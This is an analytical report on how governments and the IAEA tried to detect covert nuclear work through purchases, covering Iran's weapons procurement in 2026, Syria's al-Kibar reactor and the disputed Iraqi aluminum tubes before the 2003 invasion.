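Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In the quarter before the IAEA board met that November, inspectors went only to the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for information about its nuclear work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

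Governments have said more about Iran's weapons purchases than its nuclear ones. In June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned buying networks in China and Hong Kong that it accused of arranging arms deals worth millions of dollars (i24NEWS's *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks* (2026)). In September the Treasury and State departments sanctioned 13 more people and organisations, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan (Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (2026)). *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes purchases of electronics for drones and aircraft, and for the organisation that builds solid-fuelled missiles.

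These cases show that Iran can still buy abroad, but they are poor evidence for or against enrichment. The buyers worked for the defence ministry, whose industries once made centrifuge parts too, so an order from the ministry could be for a missile project or a nuclear one. Washington was at war with Iran when it chose which networks to publicise, so the absence of centrifuge goods from its announcements may reflect its priorities or its wish to protect sources.

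Iran also needs fewer imports than it once did. The contractor who worked on the P-2 centrifuge in 2002 told inspectors that he had found all his raw materials and small parts in Iran, except for bearings, oils and magnets. A rebuilt enrichment plant could leave a much smaller trail of foreign purchases than Natanz did.

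## Why was Syria's reactor not found from what was bought for it?

Between about 2001 and 2007, Syria built a plutonium-producing reactor in its eastern desert with help from North Korea. By 2003 Western intelligence agencies had followed North Korean buyers and some of their purchases to Syria, but they could not tell what the Syrians were building, or where. They found out for certain in the spring of 2007, from photographs of the building's interior, and Israel bombed it that September. In Iran, too, governments had identified a buyer years before anyone announced the site. The Syrian case is more extreme because US analysts eventually had a satellite image of the right building and still could not tell that it was a reactor.

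### The building at al-Kibar

The site is named after the nearest town, al-Kibar, and lies in a canyon near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. The reactor was gas-cooled with a graphite core and closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, which made the plutonium for North Korea's weapons. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* cites an estimate that it could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria blew up the remains in October, buried them, and maintained for years that the building was a non-nuclear military site.

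The US government said nothing publicly about the reactor until 24 April 2008, when unnamed intelligence officials presented their evidence to reporters in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Michael Hayden, then CIA director, gave a second account that September, which Jeffrey Lewis reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). Both accounts are of a success, and the administration also hoped that going public would help its negotiators get a full declaration from North Korea. The IAEA has since confirmed the central claim, but the details of who knew what, and when, still rest mainly on the officials' word.

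### What US officials knew, and when

The first important information came in 2001 and was about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. Analysts then reread older reports that they had not fully understood and concluded that the cooperation had probably started as early as 1997. In 2002, according to the briefing, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. North Korea also tried to obtain a component for a gas-cooled reactor that year.

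By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear. One of the officials said they based this on the people involved and had no details of the project or its location. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. A search of satellite images then found a large unidentified building near the river. Analysts went back through older images, but the only good ones showed a building that already looked finished from the outside.

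Dozens of photographs taken with hand-held cameras settled the question in spring 2007. They showed the inside and outside of the building at several stages of construction, including the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts matched windows, doors and a ventilation duct in the photographs to the satellite images, which confirmed that both showed the same building.

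The officials believed that the reactor component North Korea sought in 2002 was for al-Kibar, but it is unclear from the briefing when they made that connection. They may have made it only after 2007, just as they had reinterpreted the reports from the 1990s. At the time, an analyst could easily have assumed that North Korea wanted the component to maintain its own gas-cooled reactor.

The CIA's public reports fit this reading. *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* (Crail, 2008) found that the agency's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria. In the 2004 report, the agency raised concerns about A.Q. Khan's network instead. Unclassified reports leave out sensitive material, so the agency may have suspected more than it published.

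### Where the photographs came from

US officials refused to say who had obtained the photographs. Hayden said only that a report from a foreign partner first identified the building as a reactor. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells a fuller account that David Makovsky published in the New Yorker in 2012. In that account, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 while he was at an IAEA board meeting. In less than an hour they copied the contents of his computer, which included pictures from inside the reactor building.

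Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence at the time, told the broadcaster Al Sharq in August 2026 that in 2006 Israel had known perhaps "5 or 6 out of 100" of what there was to know. He credited the breakthrough to an operation involving a Syrian scientist.

Hayden argued that the CIA would soon have reached the same conclusion without its partner's report, because in spring 2007 the Syrians laid pipes for a large cooling system down to the Euphrates, and he thought these would have left little doubt. This is plausible, since the agency had already marked the building as suspicious, and its analysts had tested and rejected the ideas that it was a conventional power plant or a water treatment works. But the warning would have come very late. The Syrians finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, and US officials thought the reactor could have started at any time after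 that, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

### The North Korean buyers

Purchases did help the agencies learn who was involved. *North Korea Funneled Reactor Parts to Damascus* (Wright and Warrick, Washington Post, 2008) reported that the main link was Namchongang Trading, a North Korean company run by Yun Ho-jin. American and European officials told the reporters that the company had bought key materials from sellers in China, and probably in Europe, and secretly sent them to the building site. Western agencies tracked its employees and purchases to Syria in 2003.

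The IAEA also asked Syria about a North Korean import-export company with an office there, but did not name the company in its reports. Syria denied the allegations. In July 2009 the UN Security Council sanctioned Namchongang and Yun, but North Korean Economy Watch lists the grounds as vacuum pumps and aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, which were unrelated to a graphite reactor.

The Post's account rests on unnamed officials, but it is consistent with the briefing, which also gives 2003 as the year analysts decided that the cooperation was probably nuclear. The account suggests that the buyer's identity was a better clue than the goods. A pump ordered by a Syrian water company means very little, but an analyst would take more interest in the same pump if the buyer also shopped for North Korea's nuclear programme. Even so, the agencies could not tell which deliveries mattered just from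 knowing the company. The briefing mentions a cargo that went from North Korea "most likely" to the reactor site in 2006, and Crail notes that the officials did not say whether they knew what was in it.

Lewis wondered whether Syria had needed North Korea as much as the officials believed. The officials knew North Koreans were involved, but they seemed to infer how much that help mattered largely from the reactor's resemblance to Yongbyon, which was itself based on older designs. If the Syrians could have done more on their own, he suggested, they might have concluded afterwards that the main effect of involving North Korea had been to expose the project.

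### Graphite, barite and pumps

The IAEA learned about the project only when Washington shared its evidence in April 2008. The agency had said in October 2007 that it had no information of any undeclared nuclear facility in Syria. In June 2008 it got a single visit to the site and asked about three kinds of purchase. Syria replied that all three were civilian, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009). The last column of the table is based on the agency's 2011 report of the same title.

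| Item | Use in a graphite reactor | Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pumps | Bringing river water to cool the reactor | Water purification | Before the bombing, pipes could carry river water to the building, and none led to the treatment plant |
| Graphite | Slowing neutrons in the core | The steel industry | Graphite particles at the site, too small to test for reactor purity |
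| Barium sulphate (barite) | Making concrete better at blocking radiation | Shielding for hospital radiation therapy rooms | Shipping papers that gave the end use as acid filtration |

The evidence against Syria from the pumps came from the layout of the site. Inspectors found the pumps working and judged them capable of cooling a reactor of 25 megawatts (thermal), the size of the one at Yongbyon. Satellite images showed what no invoice could have, that Syria connected the pumps to the water treatment plant only after the bombing.

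The graphite is weaker evidence, because steelworks do use it in large quantities and the IAEA did not establish where the particles found at the site came from. The IAEA reported that Syria had sought a large quantity of graphite, but did not show that this graphite ended up in the reactor.

Barite is the only case in which the purchase records undermined Syria's explanation. Othman's own organisation, the Atomic Energy Commission, bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. It could plausibly have ordered shielding material for hospitals, but the shipping papers conflicted with that use. After Israel destroyed the building, the commission asked for the deliveries to stop and left the rest of the order uncollected.

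The timing is suspicious, but an analyst could have noticed it only after the bombing. An official who read the shipping papers in 2004 would have seen an ordinary mineral bought for an ordinary industrial purpose. Even knowing of the contradiction, the IAEA concluded only that it could not rule out that Syria had wanted the barite for nuclear facilities. The agency's firmer judgment in 2011, that the building was "very likely" a reactor, rested mainly on the building's dimensions and layout, the cooling arrangements, and uranium particles in samples from the site.

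The three purchases are more suspicious together than separately. A buyer who seeks graphite, radiation shielding and river pumps at the same time, and who associates with North Korean nuclear engineers, could well be building a graphite reactor. But the IAEA described purchases by several Syrian entities, and the public record does not show that any agency considered the orders together before September 2007.

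### Why the purchases gave so little away

Syria got its reactor design and much of its expertise from one government, North Korea. Libya's centrifuge order had spread work across 13 countries, which gave many people the chance to reveal it, whereas North Korea could send its own engineers and cargo without involving a foreign manufacturer. North Korea was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its exports did not go through any member's licensing office. It was still a party to the NPT when construction began, and the treaty forbade it to supply a reactor without IAEA safeguards. It ignored that rule, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The Security Council banned North Korean exports of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger-list goods in October 2006, Crail notes, but by then construction at al-Kibar had been under way for about five years.

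North Korea's purchases from other countries could have left records of licence applications or refusals. But an exporter who dealt with Namchongang would probably have thought the customer was North Korea, and the export records could also have listed North Korea as the customer.

The materials for such a reactor are also less distinctive than centrifuge parts. Much of a graphite reactor consists of concrete, steel, pipes and pumps. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls graphite pure enough for reactors, but not barite, cement or ordinary water pumps. And because the reactor could run on natural uranium, Syria did not need to buy enrichment equipment, which many governments were watching for.

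Once analysts had identified the region and the building, Syria's disguise mattered more than its purchasing. The reactor hall had the same side profile as Yongbyon's, but the builders enclosed it in thin walls and a light roof, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Officials said they saw no sign of the heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling they would expect at a reactor. Analysts look for similar signs, especially power and cooling, when they search satellite images for data centres.

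The project was kept secret inside Syria too. Al Majalla says Mohammed Suleiman, President Bashar al-Assad's adviser on arms procurement and strategic weapons, ran it outside the normal defence establishment. According to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, Suleiman kept sensitive messages off electronic networks. A former director at a Syrian military research centre told Al Sharq that staff went to the site for particular tasks and learned nothing beyond their own field. American diplomats knew who Syria's chief buyer was by January 2006, when a US embassy cable called Suleiman the "presidential advisor responsible for procurement". But in March 2007 the embassy was still complaining that his activities were too little known to make him an easy target for sanctions.

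### How sure the officials were about a weapon

The officials had high confidence that al-Kibar was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor. They told President Bush, with low confidence, that it was for a weapons programme.

They saw no use for the reactor except making plutonium, because it had no power lines and they considered it poorly suited to research. They explained the low grade by saying that a weapons programme would also need a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and they knew of none near al-Kibar. They also had no evidence to offer of work on a weapon design, and when a reporter asked where Syria would have got its uranium, they had nothing they could share.

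Crail pointed out that without a known source of fuel, it was unclear when the reactor could have started full operation. A critic could have gone further and used the missing fuel to argue against the whole assessment, because a reactor without fuel is useless.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Rebels toppled Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the IAEA visit the places it had asked about for years. On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency about a previously undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, visited it in August with inspectors. They had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, he said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

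The IAEA's confidential report of 1 September lists about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The report also lists a plant in Syria that had made the fuel. At al-Kibar, workers had dug up cooling equipment that the agency called consistent with a nuclear reactor. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) adds that the IAEA linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the separation of plutonium.

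The correct date for these inspections is August 2026, since Syria declared the site only that July, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) also reports. The summary attached to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) dates them to August 2024, when Assad was still in power, probably because the IAEA did take samples that year at three locations related to al-Kibar. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) describes the uranium particles in those samples.

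The officials of 2008 were therefore right about the reactor, but their intelligence was too limited to show that Syria had been making the fuel itself. Outside analysts had come closer to identifying the source. NTI mentions an alleged stock of 50 tonnes of natural uranium, citing a 2015 report by Albright and two colleagues.

The new evidence also strengthens the case that Syria wanted plutonium for weapons, although Grossi said only that the reactor's design was very efficient at producing weapons material and that "intentions cannot be judged". Around 9 September, the agency's board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer breaking its obligations, according to Murphy (2026).

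Nobody has publicly explained where the uranium came from. Syria had a small plant at Homs that recovered uranium while purifying phosphoric acid, but inspectors who visited in 2004 saw only hundreds of kilograms of uranium concentrate there. In its *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), the British government said it was waiting for the agency to report on the uranium's origin. If Syria imported the uranium, tens of tonnes crossed its borders, and no government has said that it noticed.

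## Were Iraq's aluminum tubes suited to centrifuges or to rockets?

The tubes had the same alloy and main dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had been making since the 1980s. Engineers could also have turned them into centrifuge rotors, but this would probably have taken years and produced a poor centrifuge. The agencies had struggled to learn what buyers were ordering in Syria's case, but in Iraq's they had the specifications, the price and samples of the tubes, so their disagreement was mostly about engineering, which specialists could check.

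### The order and the seizure

US agencies learned in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminum alloy. Each tube was to be 900 mm long, with an outer diameter of 81 mm, an inner diameter of 74.4 mm and a wall 3.3 mm thick. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodized, a treatment that thickens the metal's natural oxide layer to protect the surface.

*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order through interviews with the middlemen. In 2000 Iraq's arms-production authority, the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), hired a Baghdad trader to supply the tubes at a fixed price of about $15 each, or $900,000 in all. The trader went to a company in Amman owned by Bashir Ibrahim, an Iraqi who had worked with MIC for 20 years. Ibrahim found an Australian firm that represented Kam Kiu, a Chinese aluminum manufacturer. Kam Kiu did not make 81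 mm tubes, and the Australian firm sent 70 mm samples, the standard size for American and Canadian rockets. Ibrahim's company insisted on 81 mm.

Kam Kiu had made only about 2,000 tubes by May 2001. It shipped them from Hong Kong on 26 May, and within days the Chinese government asked it to stop production in response to American objections. The Australian exporter asked Ibrahim what the tubes were for. He replied that a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from the firm, signed by a Bob Abraham, confirmed it. When Albright telephoned Abraham in 2003, the man who answered admitted that he was Ibrahim.

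Jordan seized the container, which gave US agencies their samples. The stated end use was false, but this did not favour either explanation. UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing the tubes this way for rockets or centrifuges, so it would have had to lie for either use.

### Seven sets of dimensions

The CIA compared the tubes with two old centrifuge designs. The American physicist Jesse Beams developed one during the Second World War, and the engineer Gernot Zippe described the other in an unclassified report on his laboratory work. Iraq had built its own version of the Beams machine, with oil bearings, before German engineers helped it build a carbon-fibre prototype in 1990.

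The rocket figures below come from drawings in *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion. Official investigators settled on the centrifuge figures after hearing from the CIA and the Department of Energy (DOE).

| Object | Length (mm) | Inner diameter (mm) | Outer diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
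| Tubes Iraq ordered | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Nasser-81 rocket (Iraq) | 868 after machining | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Medusa rocket (Italy) | 868 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Zippe rotor, closest version | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 | Another aluminum alloy |
| Beams rotor | About 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.2 | Another aluminum alloy |
| Iraq's oil-bearing centrifuge | 651 | 84 | 96 | 6 | Another aluminum alloy |
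| Iraq's 1990 prototype | Under 600 | – | Roughly twice that of the tubes | – | Carbon fibre |

Iraq had copied the Nasser-81, a rocket fired from the ground in barrages, from the Medusa, which aircraft fire at ground targets. According to *Iraq*, a Department of Energy technical note from September 2002, Iraq declared the rocket to the UN in 1996. IAEA inspectors found 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in the country that year and concluded that the factory was making the rockets.

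The CIA correctly pointed out that the tubes' inner diameter was within a fraction of a millimetre of that of Zippe's centrifuge, and that their length and wall thickness were close to those of Beams's. But a centrifuge with Zippe's diameter and Beams's wall thickness would have been a new design, and CIA analysts could not say which of the two existing designs they thought Iraq would build.

### Alloy, diameter and wall

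CIA and DIA analysts saw the choice of 7075-T6 as a sign of a nuclear use, because a rotor needs a very strong material and they thought a cheaper one would do for a rocket. But rocket makers commonly use this alloy. The *Case Study* reports its use in rockets made by Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries. Iraq had also declared it as the material for the Nasser-81.

DOE estimated that centrifuges made of 7075-T6 aluminum would perform about half as well as the maraging steel and carbon-fibre ones Iraq had been using before 1991, so Iraq would have needed twice as many machines, with twice as many bearings and casings. DIA's answer, in the Military Intelligence Digest's *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), was that Iraq wanted highly enriched uranium "no matter the level of technology and by any means". The CIA added that aluminum machines were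 the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help. That is a fair argument, since a country under sanctions may have to settle for a bad design. But DOE thought Iraq would go back to the carbon-fibre design, for which it already had drawings and some experience.

The diameter matters because it limits how much gas can flow through the machine. The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, whether tubes of this width could enrich uranium. Oak Ridge found that they could but were not a good choice. Iraq's 1990 prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment work as a machine with 81 mm rotors.

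Analysts on the two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the thickness of the tubes' walls. NGIC, the Army's centre for conventional weapons, thought the walls too thick for a rocket because they were about twice as thick as those of other small rockets it knew of. Its comparisons did not include the Nasser-81, whose walls are exactly as thick as the tubes'. DOE thought the walls too thick for a centrifuge rotor. A rotor with walls three times as thick as Zippe's is about three times as heavy and has three times the energy at the same speed, which the bearings have to withstand.

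The CIA replied that Zippe's report could be read as allowing walls of up to 2.8 mm, that Beams had used more than 3 mm, and that Iraq's own oil-bearing machine had used 6 mm. DOE analysts asked Zippe, who said his walls were never more than 1 mm thick. The other two examples are weak evidence because neither machine worked well. Beams never got beyond a pilot plant. Iraq's machine vibrated, leaked at the seals and never came near its intended speed.

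### Tolerances

Iraq's unusually tight tolerances (the amount by which a finished part may differ from its stated size) were the best evidence on the CIA's side. DIA's digest called a tolerance of 0.1 mm on the wall excessive for both rocket bodies and launch tubes. American rocket engineers agreed that it was tighter than necessary, although they thought the tubes would make perfectly good rockets.

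But the tolerances did not suit a centrifuge either. DOE found them two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum rotor, and they were also looser than those Iraq had used in its earlier centrifuge work. A rotor that is slightly thicker on one side will shake apart at high speed, and a thick wall makes the problem worse.

Iraq would also have had to machine the walls down to make good rotors, and it makes little sense to pay for precisely finished surfaces and then remove them. DOE suggested that the engineers were inexperienced, and that people copying somebody else's equipment often ask for tighter tolerances than they need. Before the war this was a guess, but it needed no more guesswork than the CIA's explanation.

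DIA's digest also argued that rocket propellant does not need tubes as straight and smooth as these. Albright found that the order had not specified a finish for the inside of the tubes, and that the first ones Kam Kiu made were rough inside.

### Coating and pressure tests

DIA's analysts thought the anodizing would protect the rotor from uranium hexafluoride, a highly reactive gas. The Department of Energy objected that bare aluminum already resists the gas. The coating could even cause problems that the designers would have to solve before running the machine. The sample tubes also seemed to be coated on the outside, while the gas would be inside the rotor. Missile makers commonly anodize aluminum parts to keep them from scraping and sticking as they slide past each other at launch.

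Inspectors and the Iraq Survey Group later learned that Iraq also had a simpler reason for demanding anodizing and careful packing. It had stored tubes from Germany in the open, stacked against each other, and they had corroded. A university specialist studied the damage and recommended ways to prevent it, which led to the demands. Before the war, an analyst might have thought that only a very sensitive part needed this much care.

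Iraq also tested the tubes under internal pressure. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002 noted that this stressed the metal about as much as spinning would. DOE pointed out that rotor makers normally run spin tests, whereas pressure tests are routine for rocket casings. Apart from the dimensions, the pressure testing is probably the disputed feature that most clearly favours rockets.

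### Price

The NIE treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that Iraq was buying for a project of national importance. An American manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. Most reports, including Albright's account of the Chinese order, put Iraq's price at $15 or $16.

The American quote is only a rough guide, since a manufacturer would charge less per tube for a very large order, but it shows that $17.50 was not extravagant. Ibrahim told Albright that Russian companies had asked for as much as $37 a tube, and he went elsewhere. A buyer with an urgent nuclear programme and orders from the country's leaders might have cared less about cost, though haggling does not prove that the tubes were for military rockets.

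### The spin tests

CIA contractors spun an unbalanced tube, built to Iraq's specifications, at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The NIE cited this as a rough indication that the tubes would work as rotors and said faster tests would follow.

The contractors ran those tests in January 2003. According to the *Case Study*, their first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then sent a correction with new data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 rpm, about the speed at which a Zippe machine of this width would run.

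The corrected data covered 31 tests. In one, a sample ran at 90,000 rpm for 65 minutes with no visible damage. Three other samples reached between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, and vibration deformed them. DOE did not consider this enough, because rotors in an enrichment plant have to run continuously for years. It wanted them to survive about 20 per cent above their working speed, or roughly 108,000 rpm, and none of the samples had. One DOE analyst compared relying on the CIA's result to revving a car engine briefly and concluding that the car could cross the country with the engine running that fast.

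These results do not rule out the CIA's view, since Iraq might have accepted rotors that broke often. But even a perfect result would have shown only that the tubes were strong, and rocket casings must be strong too.

### How many tubes did Iraq need?

The *Case Study* estimates that a plant using 81 mm rotors would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to supply one weapon a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, which could have supplied eight to ten weapons a year. A 900 mm tube is long enough for two rotors of Zippe's length, which probably explains why an order for 60,000 tubes would be enough for more than 100,000 machines.

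DOE thought this was far too many. No country with a secret weapons programme had ever run a plant of that size, and only Russia and a European consortium were known to operate more than 10,000 centrifuges. Even at 20 good machines a day, Iraq would have needed well over ten years to make 60,000. The agencies also had not seen Iraq order the other parts. Each rotor needs two end caps and a set of bearings, so 100,000 machines would need 200,000 end caps, and no report showed Iraq trying to buy them.

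The CIA answered that Iraq habitually bought too much and expected to reject most of the tubes, keeping perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 good ones. That may be true, but it makes the size of the order useless as evidence, because almost any large order would then fit a centrifuge plant.

NGIC argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, since Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. Its analyst did not know that Iraq produced about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have lasted six years. The order was also in line with earlier stocks, since Iraq had 160,000 such tubes in 1989. When IAEA inspectors returned, they found 13,000 finished rockets, and Iraqi officials told them that the usable old tubes would run out within 12 to 18 months.

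### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, investigators could question the people who had ordered the tubes. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's efforts to make 81 mm rockets best explained its interest in the tubes. It found no evidence of any programme to design a centrifuge with 81 mm aluminum rotors.

Its interviewees included Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991. He thought a centrifuge made from the tubes was possible but impractical. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, did not think anyone in Iraq could have redesigned the centrifuge for these tubes, and said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing its size. Iraq had needed two and a half years just to understand the working design it got from abroad.

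These men had reason to deny a nuclear purpose, and the investigators noted that Jaffar's accounts tended to vary, but their denials are more credible alongside the other evidence. Albright reports that three senior Iraqi nuclear scientists denied any centrifuge work with the tubes, and that one of them later revealed banned nuclear items hidden from UN inspectors. If he had lied about the tubes, he would probably have admitted that too.

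The investigators also learned why the tolerances were so tight. The Nasser-81 was inaccurate, and in 2000 the head of MIC, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, had a committee look into it. The committee blamed differences in weight between rockets, among other things, and decided that the tube's weight should vary by no more than 30 grams, whereas a 1997 drawing had allowed 150. It finished that September, some six months before US agencies heard of the order. IAEA inspectors had already found paperwork showing that each time the ministry considered changing the tolerances, a matching request went out to suppliers.

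### The evidence that fits rockets badly

Some of the Iraq Survey Group's findings fit poorly with the rocket explanation. The table shows the total variation in tube diameter that each set of specifications allowed.

| Specification | Outer diameter | Inner diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 0.4 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Tubes from Germany in the late 1980s, and Iraqi drawings from 1993 and 1997 | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
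| Imported tubes, after the committee of 2000 | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm |

Iraq had built the rocket for years with tubes made to much looser tolerances. The official who led the committee said that one aim was to return to the Italian design, but that design allowed about four times as much variation, so this aim cannot explain the tighter tolerances.

Iraq then accepted lower-quality tubes. After failing to import enough, MIC set up a project in mid-2002 to make them in Iraq. These tubes did not meet the committee's standard, and workers stacked them or put them in ordinary wooden boxes, without the wrapping that Iraq demanded from foreign suppliers. They worked well enough in flight tests, and the army approved the looser design in January 2003. Yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for tubes of the higher standard when the war began,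 so a sceptic could reasonably ask what those tubes were for.

In March 2003, Iraq told the IAEA that its old tubes met the new specifications, but a captured quality-control document shows that they did not. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission had also tested a sample tube in early 2001, although the Iraq Survey Group found that it did so for a company in the rocket programme.

The investigators blamed most of the inconsistencies on bad management. Huwaysh was rigid and demanding, and his staff feared him. Committee members tightened the specifications without studying why the rockets scattered, hoping it would help and partly wanting to seem to be doing something. The lead production engineer feared having to pay for rejected tubes, so he asked suppliers for walls twice as even as the rocket needed. Once the committee had set its standard, nobody in the rocket programme could relax it for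 imports.

This account depends largely on the engineers' own testimony, but they had no obvious reason to invent a story in which they were careless and frightened. Another reason Iraq kept looking abroad was that making tubes at home was expensive and slow. Even running continuously, the factory could produce only about 50 a day, so 60,000 would have taken more than three years.

In 2004 a foreign intelligence service reported that somebody had asked a potential supplier about tubes 84 mm wide, which could have counted against the rocket explanation because they were too large for the Nasser-81's launcher. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish that the enquiry came from Iraq. Iraq also had little reason to make it, because it already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, imported before 1990. In the months before the war it was using them up to make rocket tubes, which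 would have been an odd choice if it had wanted wider centrifuge rotors.

### Which question was close

The commission found that the agencies had got the rocket question "completely wrong" and called the centrifuge question "a closer one", which seems right. Every agency agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes and enrich uranium with them. DOE showed that this would have been a bad way to build a plant, but governments can choose bad methods, and Iraq had spent years on calutrons after other states had given them up. Honest specialists could disagree about whether the tubes were too poor a choice for Iraq to have made.

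The tubes clearly matched a known rocket, the Nasser-81. They had the same alloy, diameters and wall thickness, and inspectors had seen tens of thousands of identical tubes in 1996. Iraq had started copying the Medusa around 1984, some three years before its centrifuge programme began, so it did not invent the rocket to cover the purchase. Iraq could still have used a real rocket to disguise a different project, but Jaffar thought this would have been pointless because Iraq had trouble importing anything at all.

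The CIA's case depended on the tubes being a poor fit for rockets, but they were a good fit in every respect except their tolerances, which were hard to explain by use in a rocket. Those tolerances did not suit a centrifuge either.

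## Why did most US intelligence agencies misread the tubes?

Most US intelligence agencies misread Iraq's aluminum tubes because they focused on whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge and did little to check whether they fitted a rocket. The Department of Energy (DOE) identified the rocket they matched in May 2001, about two months after the agencies learned of the order. By then the CIA had told senior officials that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and it held that view until after the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Investigators have disagreed about how to divide the blame between the analysts and the officials who used their work.

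### From the first paper to a stalemate

At the end of 2000 the agencies agreed that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. The order for 60,000 tubes changed the CIA's view within weeks. On 10 April 2001 it told senior officials that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", without giving technical reasons. It conceded that aluminum centrifuges would be a step backward for Iraq, but noted that Iraq had successfully used outdated enrichment methods before 1991.

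Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004), in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, trace the view that the tubes were for centrifuges to a CIA engineer, whom they call only Joe at the agency's request. He had tested centrifuges at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until the government cancelled the project in 1985, and he joined the CIA about two years before Iraq ordered the tubes. He was the only analyst at WINPAC, the agency's centre for weapons intelligence, who had operated centrifuges, so few of his colleagues could check his reasoning.

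DOE answered the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were barely wide enough for a practical centrifuge, and they had seen no orders for the other parts. Iraq was also haggling with several suppliers through several agents, which looked to them more like an ordinary arms purchase than a secret bomb project. They admitted that they had not found a weapon that matched the tubes, but they found one within a month. On 9 May they reported that Iraq had bought similar tubes for a multiple rocket launcher, and that the IAEA knew of them from the Nasser factory in Baghdad.

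The CIA acknowledged in June that the tubes could be rocket bodies but considered this less likely. On 2 July, after officials had examined the seized samples, it claimed that the tubes' dimensions "match" those of Gernot Zippe's 1950s centrifuge. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later called this incorrect, but DIA analysts had found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and repeated its mistaken figure for the thickness of Zippe's rotors in their own paper.

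In an eight-page analysis on 17 August 2001, a DOE team that included veteran centrifuge specialists judged that the tubes' use in centrifuges was "credible but unlikely" and that rockets were more likely. According to Barstow and colleagues, IAEA specialists spent hours showing Joe what they thought was wrong with his calculations. British experts found it "paradoxical" that Iraq would order such finely made tubes only to rebuild each one, and Australian intelligence called the evidence "patchy and inconclusive".

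The CIA issued at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, and the Senate committee found no new argument in any of them. Two CIA reports of 12 March 2002, which went to Vice President Dick Cheney and others, cited the tubes as evidence that Iraq might be trying to restart its centrifuge programme. Congressional officials who read the two reports told reporters that neither mentioned DOE's disagreement.

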